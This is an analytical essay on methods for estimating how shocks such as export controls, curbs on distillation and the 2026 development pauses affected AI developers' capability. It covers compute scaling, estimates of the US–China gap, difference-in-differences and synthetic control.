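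Economists have long made forecasts of this kind, for example to estimate inflation if interest rates follow a particular path. *Conditional Forecasts in Dynamic Multivariate Models* (Waggoner and Zha, 1999) gives a standard method for models in which each quantity depends on the past values of all the quantities. The forecaster fixes the future path of one quantity, or confines it to a range, and computes the distribution of the others under that restriction. The method accounts for uncertainty in the model's estimated coefficients.

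Such a forecast can mislead if it relies on correlations alone. Developers tend to buy more chips when their research is going well, so low chip purchases are correlated with poor research progress. An export ban takes away chips without making the research less promising, so a statistical model that relies on this correlation will produce a forecast that is too low. The analyst therefore needs the causal effect of compute on capability.

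### From inputs to capability

After setting the path of the inputs, the analyst needs a relation that turns them into capability. The usual choice is

capability = a + b × log(effective compute)

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A method that halves the compute needed for a given result therefore counts the same as doubling the number of chips. With logarithms to base 10, a tenfold increase in effective compute adds b points.

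In the example, assume that compute grew 4.3-fold a year and algorithms became three times as efficient, so effective compute grew about 13-fold a year. A gain of 14 points a year then makes b equal to 14 ÷ log(13), or 12.6. If compute only doubles, effective compute grows sixfold and the score rises 12.6 × log(6) = 9.8 points. The constrained forecast matches the trend as long as the inputs grow at their old rate.

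The analyst also has to limit the forecast. A developer cannot use more chips than suppliers can make or than it can pay for, so the forecast should follow whichever limit is lower. The outcome measure may also have a ceiling. If a model's score on one benchmark rose from 70 to 90 per cent in a year, extending the score in a straight line would give 110 per cent a year later. Extending the underlying capability instead, then converting it to a score with the S-shaped curve of Ho and colleagues, gives 97 per cent.

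These forecasts are weakest on algorithmic efficiency, which nobody observes directly. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2 Thinking, released by the Chinese developer Moonshot in November 2025, scores 19 points higher than the original GPT-4 despite using about a fifth as much training compute. Better algorithms and data presumably explain the difference. But if an analyst infers efficiency from the capability scores themselves, the estimated relation between compute and capability will fit past data whether or not it is right.

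### Converting a compute advantage into months

Suppose two developers have equally good algorithms and their effective compute grows by the same factor g every year, but the leader always has r times as much. The follower reaches the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown r-fold. This gives

lead in months = 12 × ln(r) ÷ ln(g)

The constants a and b cancel out, so the analyst does not need to know how many points a tenfold increase is worth. Because of the logarithm, a leader that gives up compute loses less than one might expect. If g is 13, halving its compute shortens its lead by 3.2 months, however large the lead was. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, uses similar reasoning to argue that US developers could give up a large share of their compute without necessarily losing their lead over China.

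### How far behind Chinese developers are

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Most other estimates are similar. NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations puts it at six to eight months.

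Estimates of the gap vary partly because analysts measure different things. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes a backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader had the follower's current capabilities) from a forward-looking one (how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level). The two can differ widely. On 25 July 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released a Qwen3 model that scores 145.3 on the ECI. OpenAI had passed that level on 16 April with o3 (146.8), so the backward-looking gap was a little over three months. DeepSeek's V3.2, released on 1 December, scores 144.6, which is still below o3 after seven and a half months. The confidence intervals of all three scores overlap, so the order of the models is uncertain.

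A gap between models can also look larger in index points than in months. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and which include many leading Chinese models, have been four months, or 8 ECI points, behind the best closed models on average since January 2026. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months. One possible reason for the difference is that a large jump by the leader immediately widens the gap in points, while the gap in months is still counted from when the leader passed the follower's level.

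ChinaTalk argues that US companies often hold back their best models for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so it adds two months to the US lead measured by release dates. That would raise the average gap from seven months to about nine when comparing internal models.

### The Institute for Progress estimate

The observed gap is about seven months. There is no trend unaffected by distillation to extend, so the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, has estimated from inputs how large the gap would be without distillation.

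According to ChinaTalk's summary of IFP's calculation, the top US laboratories have access to roughly 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even including what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. IFP converts this advantage into a lead of about 13 months, based on how capability has scaled with compute in the past. It estimates that distillation lets the Chinese laboratories recover about 6.5 of those months, leaving a gap of 6.5 months, close to the observed one.

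If a 16-fold compute advantage gives a 13-month lead, the formula gives ln(g) = 12 × ln(16) ÷ 13 = 2.56, so effective compute must grow about 13-fold a year. That is plausible, since training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Recovering half of the lead is then equivalent to multiplying Chinese compute by the square root of 16, which is 4. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* makes the same comparison, likening distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

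Neither the ratio nor the growth rate is well established. The table shows the lead that compute alone would produce under other values.

| Yearly growth of effective compute | US advantage 5.3-fold | US advantage 16-fold | US advantage 50-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 12.4 months | 20.7 months | 29.2 months |
| 8-fold | 9.6 months | 16.0 months | 22.6 months |
| 13-fold | 7.8 months | 13.0 months | 18.3 months |
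| 20-fold | 6.7 months | 11.1 months | 15.7 months |
| 30-fold | 5.9 months | 9.8 months | 13.8 months |

The 5.3-fold figure comes from an October 2025 analysis by the US Federal Reserve, which, according to Just Security, found that the United States controls about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14 per cent. With this ratio and 13-fold growth, the predicted lead from compute alone is 7.8 months. The observed average is seven months, which leaves less than a month to attribute to distillation. The 50-fold figure is 80,000 Hours' estimate of how much more AI computing power the United States produces than China. It would leave more than 11 months to attribute to distillation and other channels.

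These ratios variously measure national capacity, leading laboratories' access to chips, and production. The laboratories' access is closest to the quantity in the formula, which favours IFP's choice. But total access is only a proxy for the chips used to develop new models, because companies also use chips to serve customers. If US companies devote a larger share of their chips to customers than Chinese ones do, the ratio for developing new models is below 16.

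The growth rate is equally disputable. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a policy report for IFP, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) note that Anthropic's benchmarking suggests a new, higher trend, while Epoch AI's shows no recent speed-up. If AI systems do accelerate research and effective compute grows 30-fold a year, a 16-fold advantage shrinks to a 9.8-month lead, though it is still worth the same number of index points.

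### How much distillation contributes

IFP's figure of 6.5 months depends on evidence that ChinaTalk calls useful but scarce, such as experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek with its reasoning model R1. Hindustan Times describes one in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples produced by its most powerful one, raising the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. This shows that distillation can transfer reasoning cheaply to a small model, but it is much weaker evidence of what distillation can do for a developer trying to build a model nearly as good as the one it copies.

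The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes roughly this objection in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026). He accepts that outputs from frontier models give a new model an efficient start in reasoning, but denies that they are the main driver of Chinese progress. He attributes the large gains to the reinforcement learning that follows. If he is right, a developer that lost access to US models would need a substitute for the starting data, and a Chinese laboratory with a good reasoning model could generate much of it. The delay would then probably be well below 6.5 months.

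However, distillation can pass on the results of a rival's reinforcement learning. US companies now devote more than half of their computing resources to techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. A follower that can copy the resulting skills avoids much of that computing. ChinaTalk adds that distillation and reinforcement learning work together in programming. A Chinese developer can train on the code and actions of a US model, check the code by running tests, and then apply its own reinforcement learning.

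*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, explains that distillation in the strict technical sense needs information that companies do not expose to customers. Outsiders can collect synthetic data, meaning text that a model has written. Lambert considers such data arguably the most useful tool a researcher has for improving models from day to day, but much of the work is finding out how to produce and use it well. This makes it hard to credit all the gains from such data to the rival that supplied it, and a good team would also have generated data from its own models.

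The amount of copying is better documented than its effect, since message counts don't show how many messages improved a model, or by how much. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate about Anthropic's finding that three Chinese firms had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. But Toner (2026) called this kind of copying, known as distillation, far from the only factor in Chinese progress. By September, Anthropic had counted more than 180 million messages from five firms over five months, according to Hindustan Times.

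Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates in the same article that the gap could almost double without distillation. His estimate agrees with IFP's but may not be independent of it, since he co-wrote IFP's policy report.

### Other ways in which followers gain

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind others. A follower can also buy training data and reinforcement learning environments months after the leaders, at a much lower price. It can read about techniques that others have already proved, hear about them informally, or steal them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) lists industrial espionage and extra chips from smuggling, rental and domestic production alongside distillation. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that followers gain somewhat more than 6.5 months in total.

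If compute alone puts Chinese developers 13 months behind and distillation recovers 6.5, the remaining 6.5 months already match the observed gap, so any further gain from drafting would make the predicted gap too small. If the internal gap is nine months, as ChinaTalk's correction implies, all channels together can recover only four months. In that case, either distillation contributes less than 6.5 months or the starting figure of 13 is too low. To leave nine months after a gain of 6.5, compute alone would have to produce a lead of 15.5 months, which implies growth of only 8.6-fold a year.

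The starting figure could be too low because the calculation assumes that both sides have equally good algorithms at the same date. If Chinese algorithms would trail by six months without drafting, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the effective advantage is about 28-fold instead of 16-fold and the lead is 15.5 months. On this view, the 13 months already includes the effect of followers' access to new ideas.

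Epoch AI's *Keeping Up with the GPTs* points out that an efficiency gain narrows the gap only if it helps developers with little compute much more than those with a lot. If Chinese developers alone found methods twice as efficient, the 16-fold ratio would fall to 8 and the lead to 9.7 months. If both sides adopted the same methods, the ratio would not change. Some observers believe that scarce chips make Chinese developers more inventive, but ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who argues that there is little reason to expect poorer laboratories to innovate faster. ChinaTalk adds that richer laboratories can run more experiments. DeepSeek's real inventions do not refute this, because the company publishes much of its work and US laboratories can use it too.

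### Whether less compute also slows algorithms

Developers need compute for experiments as well as for training their final models. A shortage could therefore reduce both physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, the two parts of effective compute. In the first example in this section, algorithms improve threefold a year despite the shortage, which may be too optimistic.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. About half would still have been possible under a cap as low as the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or with only eight Nvidia H100 chips. This suggests that a compute cap alone would not dramatically slow algorithmic progress. But the count weights minor and major improvements equally, and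 the compute needed for the more demanding innovations doubled each year.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) reach a much more pessimistic result in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They observe that compute and METR's time horizon both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress, so the growth rate of the horizon is proportional to that of compute. If compute's growth rate halves, the horizon takes twice as long to double. Using projections of OpenAI's compute, they find that AI systems would reach one-month tasks at an 80 per cent success rate seven years later than under a simple extrapolation.

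The choice of assumption changes the conclusion in the small example. When the growth of compute falls from 4.3-fold to twofold a year, its logarithm falls by about half. The baseline then rises 9.8 points a year if algorithms still improve threefold, but only 6.6 if their progress slows in proportion. With the lower baseline, the developer that gained 9 points under the ban would be above it, and the analyst would conclude that the ban had done no harm. For a single developer, it is usually more accurate to assume that algorithms keep improving at the same rate, because the developer can adopt methods found elsewhere. The proportional model suits a slowdown of the whole industry better, because nobody then has spare compute to discover new methods.

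### What the export controls have cost China

The United States began to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. This shock is different from a cut-off of distillation, and its baseline is the compute that Chinese developers would have had without the restrictions. Extending the earlier trend in chip demand cannot give this baseline, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the controls began. Chinese demand before October 2022 shows little about what companies would have bought in the boom that followed.

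Kyle Chan, a researcher who testified before a House committee in April 2026, attributes the shortage of compute at Chinese laboratories, particularly startups, to a combination of export controls and limited capital. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. Chan's diagnosis implies that many Chinese developers could not have afforded American quantities of chips even without the controls. Under the simplest assumption, that China would otherwise have matched US compute, the controls account for the whole 13-month compute lead, but this leaves out the effect of limited capital.

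The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* uses a more modest baseline, in which Chinese compute costs about 60 per cent more than it would without sanctions. Without them, the same spending would have bought Chinese companies 1.6 times as much compute. The following table applies this and other assumptions to the 16-fold advantage, with effective compute growing 13-fold a year.

| Chinese compute without controls | US advantage | Lead from compute | Months due to the controls |
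|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times the actual amount | 10-fold | 10.8 | 2.2 |
| 4 times the actual amount | 4-fold | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Equal to US compute | none | 0 | 13.0 |

The first row may be too low, since cheaper and more reliable supplies could have attracted more investment. The last row is almost certainly too high. For the startups, a figure nearer the first row seems more reasonable, while Alibaba or ByteDance, which have large incomes from other businesses, might have bought several times as many chips.

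The effect also depends on distillation. If distillation always recovers half of the compute lead, the controls in the first row widened the observed gap by 1.1 months. If it recovers a fixed 6.5 months, they widened the gap by the full 2.2 months. Chip shortages may encourage developers to distil, so an analyst should not estimate the two effects separately and then add them.

Enforcement has been much looser than the rules suggest. 80,000 Hours describes Chinese companies buying more than a million gaming and design graphics cards that fall just below the legal limits, obtaining smuggled chips and, above all, renting restricted chips in other countries. It expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) criticizes US officials for taking months to act on warnings. It still concludes that the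 controls slowed China substantially, and that they affect the whole ecosystem more than any single training run. A company may have enough chips to train one excellent model but too few to run experiments and serve customers. An estimate based only on the best Chinese model would miss those shortages.

Public claims about the controls often refer to different quantities. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quoted in Fortune (2025), considers a US lead of more than a year or two unrealistic even with extremely aggressive controls. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and favours tighter rules, argues that closing the loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Both figures are total leads under future policies, so they cannot be compared directly with the 2.2 months in the table, which is the part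 of the present lead that existing controls caused.

For the same reason, a shrinking gap does not prove that the controls failed. If the UK estimates are right, the lag fell by two or three months between 2025 and 2026. It might have fallen further without controls.

### The restrictions of autumn 2026

In the second half of 2026, US companies and the US government made distillation and chip rental harder. Anthropic and OpenAI hid their models' full reasoning and stepped up detection of attempts to extract it. Anthropic reports that distillers now collect 90 to 99 per cent less data. OpenAI's testers now recover hidden reasoning in under 1 per cent of attempts, down from 54 per cent, according to ChinaTalk. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips in Asian data centres to Chinese companies, and on 16 November the US government announced further limits on China's access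 to chips, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

These measures test the competing baselines. If IFP is right and the measures hold, the gap should eventually widen from about 6.5 months towards 13, but if Millidge is right, cutting off distillation should change it much less. The difference would take time to appear, because the backward-looking gap can grow by at most one month per month, even if Chinese progress stops.

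Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* contrasts Mozilla's September estimate of a three-to-six-month gap for open-weight models with a possible gap of nine months. To widen from six months to nine by December, the gap would have to grow at its maximum rate, with no Chinese progress at all. Nine months is therefore better understood as a forecast than as a measured effect. The article also reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis recently changed its index, which lowered Chinese models' relative position, so part of any apparent widening on that index comes from the new method.

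Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, has reportedly postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with the new defences against distillation. These two restrictions arrived within months of each other, so if the gap widens, its size alone will not show how much each contributed.

ByteDance's case partly isolates the effect of distillation, because its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would not distil other firms' models. He acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result, according to Hindustan Times. This supports the view that distillation matters, but Zhang did not say how many months behind the company was, and AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* notes that he also doubted whether copying could ever take a company past the leaders. A company that gives up distillation to build its own methods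 may accept a larger early loss than one that is forced to stop and looks for the quickest substitute.

Developers forced to rely on data harvested from US models have several substitutes if direct access is cut. ChinaTalk describes resellers who offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, some of whom also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. In programming, developers can still see a US model's actions when its reasoning is hidden. A 90 per cent fall in harvested data could therefore remove much less than 90 per cent of the benefit, especially if the developers keep the most useful tenth.

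OpenAI's slowdown in the summer of 2026 may have reduced the gap between US and Chinese developers just as the restrictions began to widen it. In that case, an analyst who assumes that US progress continued at its usual rate would underestimate how much the restrictions set back Chinese developers.

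## Using other developers as a comparison group

When an advance after the shock benefits the whole industry, other developers' scores rise too, so an analyst can use their progress to estimate how much the affected developer would have gained without the shock. The affected developer's own trend from before the shock can't reveal such an advance.

### Difference-in-differences

The simplest way to do this is difference-in-differences. The analyst takes the affected developer's gain over some period and subtracts the gain of a comparison developer over the same period:

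effect = (affected after − affected before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Suppose a developer under an export ban rises from 150 to 154 index points in six months, while an unaffected developer rises from 140 to 149. The estimated effect of the ban is 4 − 9 = −5 points. If the first developer had been gaining 7 points every six months before the ban, extrapolating that trend gives an effect of 4 − 7 = −3 points. The comparison gives a larger loss because the unaffected developer gained 9 points rather than 7, and the analyst assumes the first developer would have done the same without the ban.

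Using another developer as a comparison assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the shock both developers would have gained the same number of points, whatever their starting levels. Similar gains in earlier years make this assumption more plausible but cannot confirm it. Whether it holds also depends on the scale used to measure progress. If one developer's time horizon grows from 4 to 8 hours and another's from 8 to 16, their progress is parallel in doublings but not in hours.

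Arkhangelsky and Imbens consider parallel trends unlikely to hold over long periods for many units, and they advise against routine use of the standard estimator. An industry-wide advance, for instance, may not help every developer equally. If a developer with plenty of chips gains 6 points from a new method and one with few chips gains 3, the difference-in-differences estimate will be a 3-point effect even if no shock occurred. Arkhangelsky and Imbens prefer methods that weight the comparison units or allow common influences to affect each unit differently.

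### Synthetic control and the California tobacco law

The best-known weighting method is synthetic control, which compares the affected unit with a blend of J others:

Ŷ(0) = w1 × Y1 + w2 × Y2 + … + wJ × YJ

The weights cannot be negative and must sum to 1. The analyst chooses them so that the blend follows the affected unit as closely as possible before T0, then keeps them fixed. For example, if one developer scored 136 and then 142 before a shock, and another scored 144 and then 152, an equal blend of the two matches an affected developer that scored 140 and then 147. If the first two later score 148 and 160, the baseline is 154. If the affected developer then scores 151, the estimated effect is −3.

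The standard demonstration is a study of cigarette sales in California, where voters approved Proposition 99 in November 1988. The law added 25 cents to the tax on a pack and paid for anti-smoking campaigns. *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2010) estimated its effect on sales per person. The paper also cites figures that allow a rough difference-in-differences estimate. Californian consumption was 22.5 packs per person a year below the national average before the law and 40.4 below it ten years later, which gives an effect of −17.9 packs. But California had already begun to diverge from the rest of the country in the late 1970s, and several other states later passed similar laws.

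Abadie and colleagues excluded the District of Columbia and 11 states that adopted large tobacco programmes or tax rises of their own. The procedure then combined five of the remaining 38 states into a synthetic California: Utah (33 per cent), Nevada (23), Montana (20), Colorado (16) and Connecticut (7). In 1988 cigarette sales were 91.6 packs per person in the synthetic California, 90.1 in the real one and 114.2 on average across the 38 states. By 2000, after the law, Californians were buying about 26 fewer packs per person a year than the synthetic California. The average reduction from 1989 to 2000 was almost 20 packs, or roughly a quarter.

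To see whether chance could produce such a gap, Abadie and colleagues applied the same procedure to each of the 38 other states as if it had passed the law. They divided each state's average squared error after 1988 by its average squared error before, so that a poor initial fit would not be mistaken for a large effect. California's ratio was about 130, the highest of the 39. If the law had been assigned to a state at random, the chance of California ranking first would have been 1 in 39, or 0.026.

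### Few developers, irregular releases and short histories

Few AI developers are available as comparison units. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists eight that were at or near the frontier between 2023 and 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral AI and Alibaba. A study of OpenAI would have seven candidates. DeepSeek and Alibaba are poor choices for the second half of 2026, because the new limits on chips and distillation were a shock to Chinese developers. With so few candidates, even a first-place ranking for OpenAI in a placebo test would be weak evidence of an effect.

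Cigarette sales were also available for every state in every year. Arkhangelsky and Imbens assume such regular data for most of their survey, but AI developers release models on different dates. Take two developers that each gain 7 points every six months, one releasing in January and July and the other in April and October. From the start of March to the end of May, the first gains nothing and the second gains 7 points. The difference-in-differences estimate for the first developer is then a loss of 7 points, even though there was no shock.

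The analyst can avoid this by drawing a line between each developer's releases and comparing points on the lines. But if a line joins a model released before T0 to one released after it, the pre-shock values on that line partly reflect the shock. Estimating the weights only from releases before T0 is safer but leaves even less data.

If the affected developer is the leader, no blend of the others can match it, because an average with non-negative weights that sum to 1 can't exceed its highest component. New Hampshire had the highest cigarette sales of all the comparison states in every year before the law, and its synthetic version missed by about 59 packs in a typical year, compared with less than 2 for California. Similarly, if OpenAI scores 160 and its rivals score 155, 152 and 148, the best blend is the 155 developer alone. If a shock then lowered OpenAI's score by 3 points, it would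 still be 2 points above the blend, and a comparison of levels would show a gain.

*Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021) suggests matching changes, or deviations from each unit's earlier average, when no blend of other units can match the levels. In the example, OpenAI's lead over the blend falls from 5 points to 2, which gives the correct effect of −3 points. But Abadie warns that this fails where a unit's level affects its growth, as in economic theories in which poorer countries grow faster as they catch up. AI developers may well follow this pattern. If followers gain 16 points a year by copying the leader while the leader gains 14, comparing gains would show a 1-point loss for the leader after six months, even without a shock. Taking differences also adds noise. If each score has an independent standard error of 1 point, the change between two scores has a standard error of about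 1.4 points.

The last difference from the California study is that Abadie and colleagues had 19 years of data before the law, while a developer may have released only four comparable models before a shock. With seven comparison developers, the analyst can freely choose six weights. Abadie cautions that a blend can then match the past closely by accident and still fail to predict what follows. Adding other good predictors of later scores, which might include each developer's compute and research staff, reduces this risk. A longer window is only a partial fix, because developers adopted reasoning training at different times, and a blend that matched OpenAI in 2023 may not have responded as OpenAI did afterwards.

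For these reasons, I don't expect a synthetic control to give a useful estimate for a single leading developer, even if the shock affected only that developer.

### How spillovers bias the estimate

The methods described so far assume that the shock does not affect the comparison developers. Any such effect, called a spillover, shifts the baseline. Suppose an export ban lowers the affected developer's score by 3 index points. If it also lowers each rival's score by 1 point, perhaps because they can no longer learn from that developer's releases, the baseline is 1 point too low and the estimated loss is 2 points. If each rival instead gains 1 point, for instance by hiring the developer's researchers or buying its unused chips, the estimated loss is 4 points.

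| True effect on the affected developer | Effect on each rival | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1 | −2 |
| −3 | 0 | −3 |
| −3 | +1 | −4 |
| −3 | −3 | 0 |

When the spillovers differ between rivals, each one counts in proportion to its weight. Cao and Dowd (2019), in *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects*, give the bias as

bias = −(w1 × spillover 1 + w2 × spillover 2 + … + wJ × spillover J)

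Synthetic control can do worse than a plain average when the shock also affects the rivals most similar to the affected developer. Suppose the shock makes one of four rivals lose 2 points and doesn't affect the others. With equal weights the bias is 0.5 points, but if that rival gets a weight of 0.8 because it closely resembles the affected developer, the bias is 1.6 points. In AI, the closest rivals are likely to be the most exposed, since they compete for the same customers and staff.

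Cao and Dowd found this problem in the California study. Nevada borders California and made up almost a quarter of the synthetic California. If Californians bought cigarettes there to avoid the tax, Nevada's sales rose and the baseline was too high. Abadie and colleagues had considered cross-border purchases but judged them small. Cao and Dowd estimated significant spillovers into Nevada in 1989 and 1990, and after correcting for them could not distinguish the law's effect in those two years from zero. Their baseline for later years was close to the original one.

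### Removing or estimating the spillovers

One remedy is to drop every rival affected by the shock. *Spillover Detection for Donor Selection in Synthetic Control Models* (O'Riordan and Gilligan-Lee, 2024) proposes identifying them by predicting each comparison unit's values after the shock from data before it. For AI, this requires a reliable forecast for every rival, which is as hard to obtain as one for the developer being studied.

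Dropping rivals can also make the estimate less accurate. Cao and Dowd simulated 51 units, in which one had a direct effect of 5 and 13 others had a spillover of 3. Using only the 37 unaffected units for comparison gave a typical error of 1.1 when those units closely resembled the directly affected one, but 3.8 when they were very different. An analyst who removes OpenAI's closest competitors and keeps the distant followers is in a position similar to the second case.

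The alternative is to keep the affected rivals and estimate the effects on them as well, as *The inclusive Synthetic Control Method* (2024) proposes. Let a be the effect on developer A and b the effect on developer B. Suppose each one's synthetic control gives the other a weight of 0.5 and assigns the rest to unaffected developers. The gaps between the real and synthetic scores are then

gap for A = a − 0.5 × b

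gap for B = b − 0.5 × a

If the observed gaps are −2.5 and +0.5, the solution is a = −3 and b = −1. B's gap alone looks like a small gain, although B lost a point. But the calculation needs some unaffected developers. If A and B were each other's only comparison, the gaps would be a − b and b − a. These give the same equation, so no amount of data would separate the two effects.

Cao and Dowd's correction also requires the analyst to specify in advance which units may be affected. Their simulation used 50 periods before the shock, and no AI developer has a comparable record.

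### The summer of 2026

OpenAI's slowdown came within weeks of pauses or delays at other developers. Abadie advises excluding units that experience an intervention similar to the one under study, but this removes the rivals closest to OpenAI. Keeping them in would understate the slowdown's effect. If a two-week halt set OpenAI back about half a point and a one-week halt set a rival back half as much, difference-in-differences would give an estimated loss of only about a quarter of a point. If both halted for two weeks, the estimate would be zero.

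This relative loss is enough for an investor who wants to know whether the slowdown made OpenAI lose its lead, because a delay that every developer shared doesn't affect the answer. A regulator who wants to know how much the pauses slowed AI development also needs to count the shared delay.

*scpi* (Cattaneo, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes a design for events that reach units at different times, in which units affected later serve as comparisons for those affected earlier. A developer that paused in September could in principle serve as a comparison for one that paused in August, but only until its own pause began, and few developers release a new model in so short an interval.

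Followers that kept working are also flawed comparisons, because they learn from the leader's releases. Suppose a shock leaves the leader 3 points below its baseline for a year, and after six months the followers fall 1 point below theirs because they have less to copy. The estimated loss is then 3 points for the first half-year and 2 for the second. The leader appears to recover because its followers have fallen.

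Such a bias can still be informative if its direction is known. Abadie notes that if reunification also hurt Austria, which has the largest weight in a synthetic West Germany, the estimated damage to West Germany is a lower bound on the true damage. Similarly, if the events of summer 2026 harmed every comparison developer, the estimate would be a lower bound on OpenAI's loss, before allowing for noise. This does not hold if some rivals gained customers or staff from the slowdown.

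### Comparisons within one company

A shock that stops only part of a developer's work allows a comparison between types of task. Suppose a company halts training on computer security but continues it on mathematics. If its next model gains 3 points on security and 6 on mathematics, and both would otherwise have gained equally, the shock's estimated effect on security is −3 points. A change in the company's budget or general methods affects both scores and largely cancels out. This comparison depends much less on whether other developers also paused, and it is no harder to use for a leading developer than for one that is behind.

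The statistical model behind the ECI can produce the two scores. Ho and colleagues split benchmarks into those on which frontier developers report results and those on which they do not, and estimated each model's capability separately from each group. The differences between the two estimates were not much larger than those from random splits. An analyst could instead separate benchmarks whose tasks the shock affected from those whose tasks it did not, and use random splits to see how large a difference arises by chance.

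The main threat to this comparison is that developers change their priorities for reasons unrelated to the shock. In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Amin (2026) compared coding scores with scores on difficult science questions for 34 models from 10 developers. The two were strongly correlated (0.72), but the relationship differed widely between companies. DeepSeek's emphasis shifted from reasoning to coding by 15.9 percentage points relative to the overall pattern. If a shift of this size coincided with a shock, it would obscure most plausible effects of the shock.

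Spillovers can also occur inside a company. If halting security training frees chips for mathematics, the mathematics score rises and the estimated loss is too large. If security training would also have improved mathematics, the estimate is too small. When a company stops all its training, no task type is left unaffected to serve as a comparison.

### Comparisons by degree of exposure

When a shock reaches every developer, the analyst can still compare those it affected heavily with those it affected lightly. Suppose one Chinese developer relied on restricted chips for 80 per cent of its compute and another for 20 per cent. After export controls tighten, the first gains 6 points a year and the second gains 9. If they would otherwise have progressed equally and the effect is proportional to exposure, the difference of 60 percentage points in exposure reduces progress by 3 points a year, so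 full exposure would reduce it by 5. This estimate excludes any loss that both suffered equally, such as one from a general rise in chip prices.

The US government strengthened its chip controls in October 2023 and again in December 2024, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Researchers can check the comparison at both dates, since a real effect should be larger for the more exposed developers after each. However, exposure is hard to measure. The study's database covers only 10 to 20 per cent of Chinese AI supercomputer performance, and its compilers suspect that the controls encouraged secrecy. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) argues, from case studies centred on Tencent, that major Chinese firms still obtained restricted chips and trained leading models on permitted ones. A company that appears heavily exposed may therefore have lost little.

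A US order in 2026 created a much sharper difference in exposure because it singled out one developer. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), it required a licence to supply Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to a foreign person anywhere in the world. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July. Because the order restricted who could use the models, any effect on Anthropic's later capability would probably be indirect, for example through lost revenue. If foreign customers switched to rivals, those rivals would have gained from the order, and comparing Anthropic with them would exaggerate its loss.

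### Published applications

No published study found so far applies difference-in-differences or synthetic control to an AI developer's capability. The closest work measures the productivity of people who use the models. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) uses a suspension of Fable 5 to compare programmers who had been using it with others over the same period. It finds that access to the higher-scoring model did not increase the number of code changes programmers completed each week. The main assumption is again parallel trends, but frequent observations of many programmers suit the method much better than data on a handful of model releases.

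*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) shows what can go wrong without an adequate comparison. It measured changes in programmers' output around the release dates of new models, controlling for how much they had already used AI. As a check, it ran the same analysis for August 2025, a month without a release, and found an effect as large as those of the real releases. The method was picking up changes over time that were unrelated to the releases, and the study concludes that it cannot separate the effect of better models from those changes.

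## Measuring the 2026 pauses against the developers' own plans

If a company planned to start training a model in November and starts in January instead, an analyst can measure the delay as two months. This method needs neither an unaffected rival nor a long series of scores, so it suits the summer of 2026, when several leading developers paused at once. But companies often miss their schedules without any shock, and a late start does not translate directly into lower capability. Outsiders also rarely see the original schedule.

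### From a schedule to a delay

A plan-based baseline is the last schedule the developer held before it knew of the shock, corrected for its usual slippage (how late its projects run in ordinary times):

delay = actual date − (planned date + usual slippage)

Suppose a developer's last five training runs started 0, 1, 2, 3 and 9 weeks late, and the next one, after a security incident, starts six weeks late. The median slippage is two weeks, so the incident added an estimated four weeks. Using the mean slippage, three weeks, lowers the estimate to three. One of the five earlier runs started nine weeks late without an incident, so a six-week delay is weak evidence that the incident delayed the run.

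The subtraction is correct only if delays from different causes add up, but they often overlap. If the chips for the run would have arrived three weeks late anyway, six weeks of security work over the same period added only three weeks to the delay, and if the chips would have been seven weeks late, the security work added nothing.

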